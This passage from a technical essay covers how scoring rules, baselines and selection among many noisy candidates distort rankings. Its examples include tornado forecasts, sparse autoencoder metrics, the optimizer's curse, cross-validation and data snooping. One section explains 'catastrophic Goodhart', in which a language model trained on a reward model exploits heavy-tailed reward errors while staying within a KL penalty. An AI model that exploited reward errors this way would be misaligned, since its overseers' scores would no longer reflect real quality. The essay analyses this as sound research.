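A search can also get a different winner if each candidate has its own baseline. The Heidke skill score compares a forecaster with someone who issues the same number of "yes" forecasts at random. A random forecaster with Finley's 100 tornado warnings would expect $51\times100/2803=1.8$ hits and 2,653.8 correct negatives, or 2,655.6 correct forecasts in total. So Finley's score is

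$$\frac{2708-2655.6}{2803-2655.6}=0.36.$$

For "never", the random forecaster with the same number of warnings also never warns, so the score is 0.

Peirce's score is the hit rate $H$ (the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast) minus the false alarm rate $F$ (the share of quiet occasions on which he forecast one):

$$H-F=\frac{28}{51}-\frac{72}{2752}=0.52.$$

Gilbert's score looks only at the 123 occasions when a tornado occurred or Finley forecast one. It takes the hits as a share of these, after removing the 1.8 hits expected by chance from both numbers:

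$$\frac{28-1.8}{123-1.8}=0.22.$$

| Forecasts | Normalised accuracy | Heidke | Peirce | Gilbert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley's own | −0.86 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Finley's, about half the tornado forecasts withdrawn at random | −0.45 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Never a tornado | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three scores reverse the order and put Finley first. Their names vary between sources. Stephenson uses "Gilbert skill score" for the version without the chance correction, which gives Finley 0.23 and random forecasts slightly more than zero. DTC's *METplus Practical Session Guide*, a manual for weather-forecast software, notes that meteorologists sometimes call the Gilbert skill score the equitable threat score.

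Heidke's and Gilbert's scores look different but always pick the same winner on a given data set. If $x$ is the number of hits above chance and $e$ is the number of errors of both kinds, then

$$\text{Heidke}=\frac{2x}{2x+e},\qquad \text{Gilbert}=\frac{x}{x+e}=\frac{\text{Heidke}}{2-\text{Heidke}}.$$

The last expression rises whenever Heidke's score rises, so a search gains nothing by switching from one to the other.

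A forecaster can earn a positive Heidke score without beating the most accurate null candidate. Finley beat random forecasts that warn as often as he did, but he did not beat "never". The random forecasts are right 94.7% of the time, compared with 98.2% for "never", because nearly all of their 100 warnings are false alarms. JWGFVR comments that random chance is usually a poor comparison in meteorology, and suggests the long-term average or the most recent observation instead.

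Peirce's score reverses the order for a different reason. The average of Finley's accuracy on tornado occasions and his accuracy on quiet ones is $(H+1-F)/2$. Any constant answer gets one half on this measure, so rescaling gives

$$\frac{(H+1-F)/2-1/2}{1-1/2}=H-F.$$

The baseline here is the same for every candidate, so subtracting it cannot have changed the winner. Finley moved ahead because the underlying score now weights tornado and quiet occasions as if they were equally common.

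### Equitable scores

A score is equitable if every constant forecast gets the same result, usually rescaled to 0, and random forecasts get that result on average. Stephenson reports that Gandin and Murphy (1992) proved Peirce's score is the only linear equitable score for yes-or-no forecasts. A linear score gives each type of outcome a fixed number of points and averages them.

A short version of the argument goes as follows. Let $h$, $f$, $m$ and $r$ be the points for a hit, a false alarm, a miss and a correct negative, and let $p$ be the share of cases in which the event occurs. "Always yes" and "always no" must both score zero:

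$$ph+(1-p)f=0,\qquad pm+(1-p)r=0.$$

A forecaster with hit rate $H$ and false alarm rate $F$ scores

$$p\,[Hh+(1-H)m]+(1-p)\,[Ff+(1-F)r].$$

Using the two conditions to eliminate $f$ and $m$ turns this into

$$(H-F)\,[ph+(1-p)r].$$

The expression in square brackets is the score of a perfect forecaster, which is 1 by convention. The full expression therefore reduces to $H-F$, whatever points the designer started with.

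When scores are averaged over a long run, a search that maximises an equitable score therefore ranks all constant answers equally and ranks any forecaster with $H$ above $F$ higher. On a finite data set, however, random candidates score above and below zero by chance, and a search that tries thousands of them will find some well above zero.

### Versions in other fields

Psychologists and medical researchers use the Heidke score under the name Cohen's kappa, usually to measure how closely two people agree when classifying the same cases. Stephenson traces the score to Doolittle's 1888 paper. If two doctors each diagnose a rare disease in 2% of patients at random, they will agree on about 96% of patients, and kappa scores that agreement as 0.

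Cohen's kappa is also used to score clustering, the sorting of items into groups, where kappa calculated on pairs of items is called the adjusted Rand index. The unadjusted Rand index is the share of pairs that two groupings treat alike, either by putting both items together or by keeping them apart. Suppose nine of ten items belong together and the tenth is separate. A program that puts all ten in one group handles 36 of the 45 pairs correctly, so its Rand index is 0.8. The adjusted index subtracts the agreement expected from random groups of the same sizes and rescales the result, which gives this program a score of 0.

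The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between forecasts and outcomes when "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. With hits $a$, false alarms $b$, misses $c$ and correct negatives $d$, it is

$$\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}},$$

or 0.38 for Finley. It is related to Peirce's score, which changes if someone swaps the forecasts and the observations. Finley's 0.52 then becomes 0.27, because most of his warnings were wrong. The Matthews coefficient is the geometric mean of those two numbers, so a candidate needs both a good hit rate and reliable warnings to do well. For "never" the formula gives 0/0. Many programs return 0 in that case, but a search that treats an undefined value as missing could handle the null candidate unpredictably.

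In symbolic regression, Keijzer's linear scaling fits a slope and offset to every formula's output before scoring it. The error then equals the variance of the data times $1-r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the formula and the data. A constant formula gets an error equal to the variance, and no formula can do worse. Scaling changes the candidates themselves, so it can change which one wins, as it would for the bare formula $x$ in the earlier example with $y=x+10$.

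The drawback is that the constant now ranks last even when it is correct. Even a formula unrelated to the data has an average $r^2$ of $1/(n-1)$ with $n$ cases, or 0.11 with ten. The search therefore needs a penalty such as the BIC's so that the constant can rank first when it is correct.

### False alarms under Peirce's score

Each extra tornado that Finley caught would have added 1/51 to his Peirce score, and each extra false alarm would have subtracted 1/2,752. He could have issued about 54 extra false alarms for each extra hit before his score fell. A search that maximises this score should produce a rule for forecasting "yes" whenever the risk is above average, even though an above-average risk can be tiny when events are rare.

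Suppose an event happens once in 1,000 cases. A candidate with a 95% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate gets a high Peirce score, 0.85, but produces about 105 false alarms per hit (on average, 99.9 false alarms and 0.95 hits in 1,000 cases). The table compares it with a more cautious candidate.

| Candidate | Hit rate | False alarm rate | False alarms per hit | Accuracy | Peirce | Heidke | Matthews |
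|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent alarms | 95% | 10% | 105 | 0.900 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Cautious | 80% | 0.1% | 1.2 | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Never | 0% | 0% | – | 0.999 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A search on Peirce's score would return the first candidate, and searches on the Heidke or Matthews score would return the second. Warnings about this weakness in Peirce's score are standard. CAWCR notes that the score approaches the hit rate for rare events, and DTC and JWGFVR consider it more useful for frequent ones. In Finley's data, doubling the false alarms from 72 to 144 would lower the Peirce score only from 0.52 to 0.50, while the Heidke score would fall from 0.36 to 0.23.

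The first candidate may still be the right choice. JWGFVR gives the example of fog at an airport, where a missed event is so serious that frequent false alarms may be justified. Peirce's score is right for a user who would accept 999 false alarms to catch one more event. But hardly anyone who adopts the score has chosen that figure, and it changes with the frequency of the event.

Heidke's score has the opposite problem. A forecaster with the cautious candidate's hit and false alarm rates would score 0.87 if the event happened in one case in ten, 0.57 at one in 1,000 and 0.14 at one in 10,000. The forecaster is equally good at distinguishing the two outcomes in all three cases, so users can't fairly compare scores from places with different climates. *Extremal Dependence Indices* proposes other measures for rare yes-or-no events, but Ebert and Milne (2021), in a preprint of their review,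 found no consensus on how to assess forecasts of such events.

Another proposed repair has a much cheaper exploit. Stephenson recommends a score built from the odds ratio, $ad/bc$, partly because withdrawing warnings at random hardly changes it:

$$\frac{ad-bc}{ad+bc}.$$

Finley gets 0.96, and the thinned-out version of his forecasts gets 0.93. But if either $b$ or $c$ is zero, the score is a perfect 1. A forecaster who issued one correct tornado warning all spring and missed the other 50 tornadoes would score 1, because there would be no false alarms. Forecasting a tornado every time except on one obviously safe day would also score 1, because it would miss no tornadoes. Stephenson suggests testing whether the score is statistically significant, which can't be done in the usual way when a count is zero. That protects a person who runs the test, but a search that maximises only the score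 would still favour issuing a single safe warning.

### Denominators close to zero

The denominator $P-B$ is the room for improvement over the null candidate. When it is small, small changes in performance produce large changes in the normalised score. Finley's 18 districts averaged about 156 forecasts and three tornadoes each. In an average district, one extra false alarm lowers accuracy by about 0.006 but normalised accuracy by about 0.33.

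One false alarm lowers normalised accuracy by a full point in a district with a single tornado. In a district with no tornadoes, "never" is perfect, so the formula gives it 0/0, and any false alarm gives a negative number divided by zero. If a search averaged normalised accuracy over districts, those with the least information about tornadoes would influence it most, and it would mainly learn to issue no warnings there.

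The user can avoid this by adding up the numerators and denominators separately before dividing. For accuracy, this gives the same result as treating the districts as one data set, and Finley's score is again −0.86. The user can also leave out districts with too few tornadoes, but then nobody checks those districts for false alarms.

Equitable scores are also unstable when events are few. Stephenson estimates a standard error of 0.07 for Finley's Peirce score of 0.52, even with 2,803 forecasts, because the hit rate depends on only 51 tornadoes.

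### Baselines that are too weak

A normalised score can be high because the baseline is bad. The MASE compares a forecast with a baseline that repeats the previous value. On a series with occasional sales, this baseline is wrong twice for every isolated sale, once on the day and once on the day after. Its average error on the ten-day sales series is 1.78, while a forecast of zero every day has an average error of 0.80. The forecast of zero therefore gets a normalised score of 0.55 against this baseline, although it ignores all the data.

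Researchers who study the inside of language models have a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list of activations from one layer of a model as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary, and then rebuilds the list from those patterns:

$$\mathbf{x}\approx\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\sum_j z_j\mathbf{d}_j.$$

The vectors $\mathbf{d}_j$ are the dictionary, and most of the weights $z_j$ are zero for any given word. Researchers hope that each vector corresponds to a concept the model uses, such as a legal term or a friendly tone. They can't measure this directly, so they judge autoencoders by other scores.

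One common score is "loss recovered". The researcher replaces a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next word. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, define the score as

$$1-\frac{L_{\text{rec}}-L_{\text{clean}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{clean}}}=\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{rec}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{clean}}},$$

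where $L$ is the prediction loss with the reconstruction, with the original activations, or with all the activations set to zero. This is the general formula again (as is "performance gap recovered", a score for research methods). An autoencoder that always outputs zeros gets 0%, and one that reproduces the activations exactly gets 100%.

This score is weak because setting these activations to zero can wreck the model. Suppose the loss is 2 normally, 12 with zeros and 2.5 with the reconstruction. The autoencoder then scores 95%. If the baseline were a crude program that guesses each word from the one before it, with a loss of 4, the same autoencoder would score 75%.

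Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI made this criticism in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their largest autoencoder recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by the usual formula, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power. The 10% figure may make the damage sound worse than it is, since a model's loss falls slowly as its developers add computing power, but 98.2% is clearly too favourable.

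Both measures depend only on the loss and improve as it falls, so researchers comparing autoencoders for the same layer of the same model will choose the same one with either measure. But the weak baseline compresses the scores of good and mediocre autoencoders into a narrow range near 100%, makes a cut-off at zero useless, and distorts averages over layers when deleting the activations does more damage at some layers than at others.

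*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this score, with the same formula and zero baseline, as its main check on whether a reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour. In one set of runs in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), five times as much training data raised loss recovered only from 0.972 to 0.976. The extra data may have helped very little, but that is hard to judge from a score so close to its maximum.

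A stronger baseline would not rule out every useless autoencoder, because some can reconstruct activations perfectly. Gao and colleagues describe one with an unlimited dictionary that assigns a separate pattern to every possible list of activations. It reproduces each list exactly using only one pattern, so it is also as sparse as possible. It would score 100% against any baseline, but a researcher would learn nothing from its dictionary about how the model works.

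### High scores with most of the features missing

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good reconstruction means that an autoencoder has found the right patterns. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known patterns, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder on them, each with a dictionary size equal to the number of patterns. The researchers measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is $R^2$ with the average activation as the baseline.

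When some patterns were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the true patterns and the best found 43%. Nearly all the patterns they found were among the most common. Squared error gives little weight to a pattern that is rarely active, so an autoencoder can ignore thousands of rare patterns with little increase in its error.

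These autoencoders came from ordinary training, so the experiment shows that a search can reach such solutions without anyone guiding it to them. But when all 3,200 patterns were equally common, one type of autoencoder found 99.9% of them, while another found only three despite explaining about 67% of the variance.

### Comparisons with random dictionaries

Nobody knows the true patterns in real models, so Korznikov and colleagues built stronger baselines by making part of the autoencoder random. One keeps a random dictionary fixed during training. Another trains the dictionary but keeps the part that decides when each pattern is active fixed at random values, apart from an adjustable threshold. A "soft-frozen" version lets each dictionary vector move only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point is at least 0.8 (1 means no change in direction).

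When fully trained, one type of autoencoder on the language model Gemma-2-2B explained 85% of the variance. The general formula shows how much this result depends on the choice of baseline.

| Baseline | Variance explained by the baseline | Normalised score of the fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0 | 0.85 |
| Random dictionary | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Random activation pattern | 0.60 | 0.63 |
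| Soft-frozen dictionary | 0.79 | 0.29 |

The gaps were smaller on other tests. In one, a language model wrote a description of each pattern, and a second model used it to predict which passages activate the pattern. Full training scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen version 0.88. In another, the researchers picked the single pattern that best indicated a concept, such as whether a review was favourable. At one sparsity setting, a random dictionary and full training both scored 0.70, while guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries will always contain some that match a concept by chance.

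They conclude that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but this is true mainly of the soft-frozen version, which is hardly a null baseline because training can still change it a great deal. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length in a direction chosen by training, and there are 73,728 such vectors. The fully random dictionary is a cleaner test, and it did much worse at reconstruction and at editing the model's factual answers through changes to the patterns.

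The baselines also don't show whether ordinary training produces a nearly random dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues built them deliberately, so the results show that such candidates can score well. They noticed that in normal training, dictionary vectors stay near their starting points while the loss levels off early. This hints that ordinary autoencoders may be similar, but they present the explanation as a hypothesis.

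### Comparisons with random networks

Another kind of baseline trains the autoencoder as usual but randomises the language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters. A random model has learned nothing about language, so patterns in its activations can only come from the text or from the way the network is built.

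A language model described 100 patterns from each autoencoder, and the descriptions were tested on how well they predicted when the patterns were active. In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control that fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word scored close to chance. The autoencoder therefore appears to have found meaningful concepts in the trained model when the baseline is chance, but this advantage largely disappears when the baseline is a random network. The difference between the trained and random versions was larger in small models.

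Loss recovered can't be used to compare a trained model with a random one. Heap and colleagues point out that the score makes sense only for the trained model, because a random model predicts badly whatever the researcher does to its activations. Its loss should then be almost the same with the original activations as with zeros, so the score's denominator, which is the difference between those two losses, should be close to zero.

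*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, repeated the comparison on one layer of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The trained model scored clearly higher on most tests that use labelled concepts and slightly higher on the automated descriptions. The random model scored higher on targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether removing certain patterns disrupts the detection of one concept without affecting others. *SAEBench* cautions that this comparison may mislead, because the concept detectors were much less accurate on the random model to begin with.

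The random networks may preserve sparse structure that is already present in the text, and an autoencoder could describe that structure correctly. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. They looked for a difference that the usual scores miss by measuring how many different words or word fragments each pattern responds to. In the trained model, patterns in later layers responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. But patterns in the noise control responded to a wide range at every layer, so a search that simply maximised this measure could choose noise.

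## Picking the best of many candidates on noisy scores

Selection on noise, where luck decides which candidate wins, happens even if the score measures the right thing and is fair to every candidate. Users then expect more from the winner than it can deliver, and with few test cases the winner may have no real merit.

### The best of 1,000 coin flips

Suppose 1,000 classifiers answer yes-or-no questions by flipping coins, so each has a true accuracy of 50%. On a test of 50 cases, a typical one scores between 43% and 57%, but the best of the 1,000 scores about 73% on average. On a test of 5,000 cases, the best one averages about 52%. In both tests, the top scorer's expected accuracy on new cases is still 50%.

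The overstatement does not depend on coin flips. Let $q_i$ be the true quality of candidate $i$ and $s_i$ its measured score, and suppose that each score is unbiased, meaning that it would average $q_i$ over many tests. If $w$ is the candidate with the highest score, then

$$\mathbb{E}[s_w]=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i s_i\right]\ge\max_i\mathbb{E}[s_i]=\max_i q_i\ge\mathbb{E}[q_w].$$

The first inequality holds because the highest score in any test is at least as high as the score of the truly best candidate. When a user picks the winner after the test, noise affects which score they report, whereas a candidate picked beforehand would get an unbiased score.

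### How the overstatement grows

If $N$ candidates are equally good and their scores have independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the winner's score is too high by $e_N\sigma$ on average, where $e_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Candidates | $e_N$ | Best coin-flipper's score on 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 50.6% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 51.1% |
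| 100 | 2.51 | 51.8% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 52.3% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 52.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 53.4% |

A short calculation shows why the growth is so slow. For draws $z_1,\dots,z_N$ and any positive number $t$,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max z_i]}\le\mathbb{E}\left[e^{t\max z_i}\right]\le\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb{E}\left[e^{tz_i}\right]=Ne^{t^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $\mathbb{E}[\max z_i]\le(\ln N)/t+t/2$, which is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\ln N}$. So

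$$e_N\le\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

The noise in an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases. A search over a million candidates therefore needs only about 2.25 times as many cases as a search over 1,000 to keep the overstatement the same. Cutting the test from 5,000 cases to 50 multiplies the overstatement by ten.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) described this problem for business decisions in *The optimizer's curse*. When an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate, that option should turn out worse than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Bidders at auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

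Smith and Winkler illustrate the curse with three options that are all worth exactly zero, where each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The expected disappointment is then 0.85, as in the first row of the table above. The disappointment is smaller when one option is clearly better, because luck then decides the winner less often. The paper originally put too low a figure on it, and Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007 after a reader found an error in their simulation:

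| Separation between the options' true values | Chance of picking the best option | Expected disappointment | Figure first published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 |

At a separation of 1, the analyst picks the right option almost three times out of four but still overestimates its value by about half a standard deviation. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the decision may be sound even though the estimate is too optimistic.

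The decision can also suffer if some estimates are noisier than others. A comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an accurate label that reads 50. The other nine have labels with large random errors, and the highest reads 60. Each of those nine boxes actually holds 45 coins, so choosing the box with the highest label yields five fewer coins than choosing the accurately labeled one.

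### Shrinking the winner's score

The usual remedy is to move each score towards the average, by an amount that depends on how noisy it is. Suppose the true quality of candidates follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected quality of a candidate with score $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid s]=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(s-\mu).$$

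If the noise is negligible, the fraction is close to 1 and the score needs almost no adjustment. If the noise is much larger than the real differences between candidates, the fraction is close to 0 and the best guess for every candidate is close to the average score.

Suppose 1,000 classifiers have true accuracies that average 60% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The formula gives these expected results for the winner:

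| Test cases | Winner's measured accuracy | Winner's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | 64% |
| 5,000 | 70.0% | 69.5% |

The small test produces a much higher winning score but a worse classifier, so a researcher who compared the two searches by their winning scores would choose the wrong one.

If every candidate's score is equally noisy, shrinking changes the winner's score but not the ranking. If some scores are noisier than others, shrinking can also change the ranking, as it should for the boxes of coins.

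Knowing $\mu$ and $\tau$ is difficult, but one can estimate them from the scores, whose variance should be about $\tau^2+\sigma^2$. The scores of the 1,000 coin-flippers on 50 cases have a standard deviation of about 7 points, which is what noise alone would produce. The estimate of $\tau$ is therefore close to zero, and the formula shrinks the winner's 73% almost to 50%. *The optimizer's curse* and Smith and Winkler both recommend hierarchical Bayesian models, which do this more carefully. Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* object that the right prior is often unclear. This is a serious problem with a handful of unrelated options, but less so with thousands of similar candidates.

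### Errors with heavy tails

The formula also assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. When they are not, picking a higher score can mean getting a worse candidate.

People usually call the effect of optimising an imperfect measure Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In its mildest form, called regressional, the score is true quality plus independent noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise. When quality and noise are both normally distributed, the shrinkage formula describes this effect exactly. The winner's expected quality is lower than its score suggests, but it still rises with the score.

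Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when the expected quality stops rising. They write the score as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the error, and ask what happens to the average quality of candidates that score at least $t$ as $t$ increases. Their result for heavy-tailed errors has four assumptions:

- $V$ and $X$ are independent.
- $V$ has a finite mean.
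- $X$ is subexponential. This means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, the cause is almost always one huge error and not two fairly large ones.
- Very high quality is much rarer than very large errors. Precisely, $t^p\Pr(V>t)/\Pr(X>t)$ goes to zero for some $p>1$.

Under these assumptions,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid X+V\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V].$$

In the limit, the candidates with the highest scores are no better on average than candidates picked at random. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

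For example, let quality be standard normal and let the error exceed $x$ with probability $1/(100x^2)$, for $x$ of at least 0.1. The median error is 0.14, and each candidate has only a 1% chance of an error above 1. The table compares this error with normal noise that has a standard deviation of 1.

| Minimum score | Average quality, normal error | Average quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
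| 2 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |

The heavy-tailed error does less harm at first because it is usually small. A search needs about 230 candidates on average to find one that scores at least 3, and that candidate is usually good. Finding one that scores at least 10 takes about 10,000 candidates on average, and that candidate is close to average in true quality. Almost nothing has a true quality of 10, so an enormous error is by far the most likely explanation for such a score.

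Kwa and colleagues also prove an opposite result, in which the average quality of the selected candidates grows without limit. It holds when the error $X$ is independent of quality, $\Pr(X>t+1)/\Pr(X>t)$ goes to zero as $t$ grows, and quality has a finite mean but no upper limit. Normal errors meet the condition on the tail. An exponential error, whose tail falls by the same factor with every unit, meets the conditions of neither theorem. With standard normal quality and an exponential error with a mean of 1, the average quality levels off at 1.

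A ceiling on a score, such as accuracy, limits how large its errors can be. Picking the highest-scoring candidate is riskier with open-ended scores such as speed, profit or the sum of the circles' radii in the Vesper experiment. Ordinary sampling noise cannot produce an enormous error, but a bug in the evaluator easily can, as happened in that experiment.

### Limiting how far a model can move

Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in language models trained with human feedback. A reward model scores the language model's answers, and developers adjust the language model to raise that score. To stop it from exploiting errors in the reward model, they usually subtract a penalty from the score. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the adjusted model and the original, which measures how much the probabilities of the answers have changed.

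If the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some changes to the model make the average reward arbitrarily large while keeping the KL divergence from the original arbitrarily small. For example, if the reward is the heavy-tailed error above, rewards over 1,000 normally occur once in 100 million answers. Making them occur once in 100 adds more than 10 to the average reward and produces a divergence of about 0.13. Making rewards over a million occur once in 100,000 also adds more than 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0002. In the second case almost all the answers stay the same, so their average quality hardly changes.

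This part of the result holds without assuming independence, but it shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that the divergence and the reward would more likely both grow.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in real reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, while the results for random strings of words and symbols were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring strings found only modest rewards, for text that the chat model would almost never produce. These results are reassuring for the models tested, but light-tailed rewards do not prove that the errors are light-tailed. The researchers also think that error and quality are probably not independent in practice.

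### Overfitting the selection criterion

The theory so far treats candidates as a fixed list, but many searches adjust their candidates step by step to improve the score. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that these adjustments can make the result worse even when the score comes from cases outside the training data.

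They used cross-validation, which divides the data into parts called folds, trains the model on all but one fold, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this until every fold has been used for testing once. The score is the average test error. In their first experiment, they generated 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 cases each and tuned a classifier's settings to minimise its cross-validation error. That error kept falling during tuning, but the true error, which they could measure because they had unlimited artificial data, fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

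A second experiment compared two versions of the classifier on 13 standard data sets, most of them from real applications. The simple version has one setting for how quickly its predictions change with the inputs, while the flexible version has a separate setting for each input. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one by making all those settings equal, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. In practice, the simple version had significantly lower test error on most of the data sets, and the flexible version was significantly better on only one.

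The flexible version nevertheless had the better cross-validation score on 11 of the 13 datasets. On the heart disease data, its cross-validation error was 13% lower than the simple version's, but it misclassified 22.8% of the test cases, compared with 16.7% for the simple version. A search that chose between the two versions by cross-validation score would usually have chosen the worse one.

Cawley and Talbot conclude that a selection criterion needs low variance at least as much as low bias. If a score underestimates every candidate by the same amount, the best candidate still ranks first, but noise in an unbiased score can put a worse one ahead. They suggest remedies that also work for ordinary overfitting, such as stopping the search early, penalising extreme settings, or averaging over many settings instead of choosing the best.

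### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation provides held-out data for such a search without permanently giving up part of a small data set. With ten folds, the steps are:

1. Set aside one fold.
2. Run the whole search on the other nine, including any cross-validation that the search uses to compare candidates.
3. Score the winner on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat for the other nine folds and average the ten scores.

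For the coin-flippers, each search would find a classifier that did very well on 45 cases but got only about half of the other five right. The average accuracy on the held-out cases would be close to 50%. The ten searches may return ten different winners, so this average measures the search procedure rather than any one candidate.

A common shortcut is to choose the settings once on all the data and then cross-validate the classifier with those settings. Cawley and Talbot compared this with the nested version on their 13 data sets. The shortcut gave a lower error estimate every time, by between 0.02 and 1.2 percentage points, although the classifier had only two settings to tune. These biases are small compared with the 23 points in the coin-flipping example, but they are often as large as the differences between the algorithms researchers want to compare. Another shortcut made one of three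 equally good classifiers appear significantly better than the others.

Nested cross-validation multiplies the compute needed for the search by the number of outer folds. The extra compute is small for a classifier with two settings but large for an AlphaEvolve experiment that takes days.

### Shuffled labels and random classifiers

A permutation test estimates how often a search would find a score at least as good if the inputs had no real connection to the correct answers. The user shuffles the correct answers among the cases, which breaks any such connection, and reruns the entire search. After perhaps 999 such runs, the user counts how often the best score on shuffled data equals or exceeds the original. If it does so in 200 of them, the original score is weak evidence of a real connection.

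The test must repeat the search, not just rescore the winner. A single coin-flipper has about a 1 in 6,500 chance of getting at least 38 of 50 cases right, but the best of 1,000 has about a 14% chance. The test also assumes that the cases are interchangeable, so it needs changes for data such as daily sales, where neighbouring days resemble each other.

If the candidates are classifiers, arithmetic can replace some of this work. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, compare the best of $t$ classifiers with the best of $t$ classifiers that guess at random. If $F(k)$ is the probability that a random classifier gets at most $k$ of $n$ cases right, the expected accuracy of the best one is

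$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}k\left[F(k)^t-F(k-1)^t\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that the best of the $t$ classifiers gets exactly $k$ cases right. With two possible answers and 100 cases, the baseline rises from 50% for one classifier to 57.5% for the best of ten. With 1,000 cases, it takes more than 10,000 classifiers to raise the baseline to 57.5%.

Yauney and Mimno applied this to language models that answer questions after seeing a few examples in the prompt. The choice of examples can change accuracy greatly, so researchers often try many prompts and report the best. They tried up to 200 prompts in each of 288 combinations of model, task and number of examples. The best prompt beat the usual baseline in 255 combinations, but 56 of those results, or 22%, did not beat the best of an equal number of random classifiers. They used small, heavily compressed models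 and limited the tasks to 200 cases, so the share would probably be lower in an easier setting.

This baseline assumes that the random classifiers guess independently. Two prompts for the same model often produce the same answers, so 200 prompts may amount to far fewer independent tries, which can make the baseline too strict. The baseline can also be too lenient, because if 80% of the correct answers are "no", a model that always answers "no" easily beats random guessing.

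### Corrections from finance

The problem is especially severe for investors, because they can test any number of trading rules but have only one history of prices. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, defines data snooping as using the same data more than once to choose or test models. He presents a test of whether the best of many models really beats a benchmark, such as holding shares without trading.

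Let $\bar d_k$ be the average daily advantage of rule $k$ over the benchmark, measured over $n$ days. The test works as follows:

1. Calculate $\max_k\sqrt n\,\bar d_k$ for the real data.
2. Build an artificial history by drawing blocks of consecutive days at random from the real one. Keep the results of all the rules for each day together.
3. Calculate each rule's average advantage $\bar d_k^*$ in the artificial history, and then $\max_k\sqrt n\,(\bar d_k^*-\bar d_k)$.
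4. Repeat the second and third steps many times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which this maximum is at least as large as the real one.

Subtracting $\bar d_k$ removes each rule's apparent advantage, so the artificial results show how large the best advantage would be by luck alone. Drawing whole days preserves the similarity between rules, so 1,000 nearly identical rules count as little more than one. Sullivan, Timmermann and White applied the test to technical trading rules in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* to separate real economic content from luck. Adding many hopeless rules makes the test too cautious, because it treats each one as if it were as good as the benchmark.

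Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, offer a quicker correction. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Their method compares the winner's ratio $S$ with $S_0$, the expected best ratio among $N$ strategies that have no skill:

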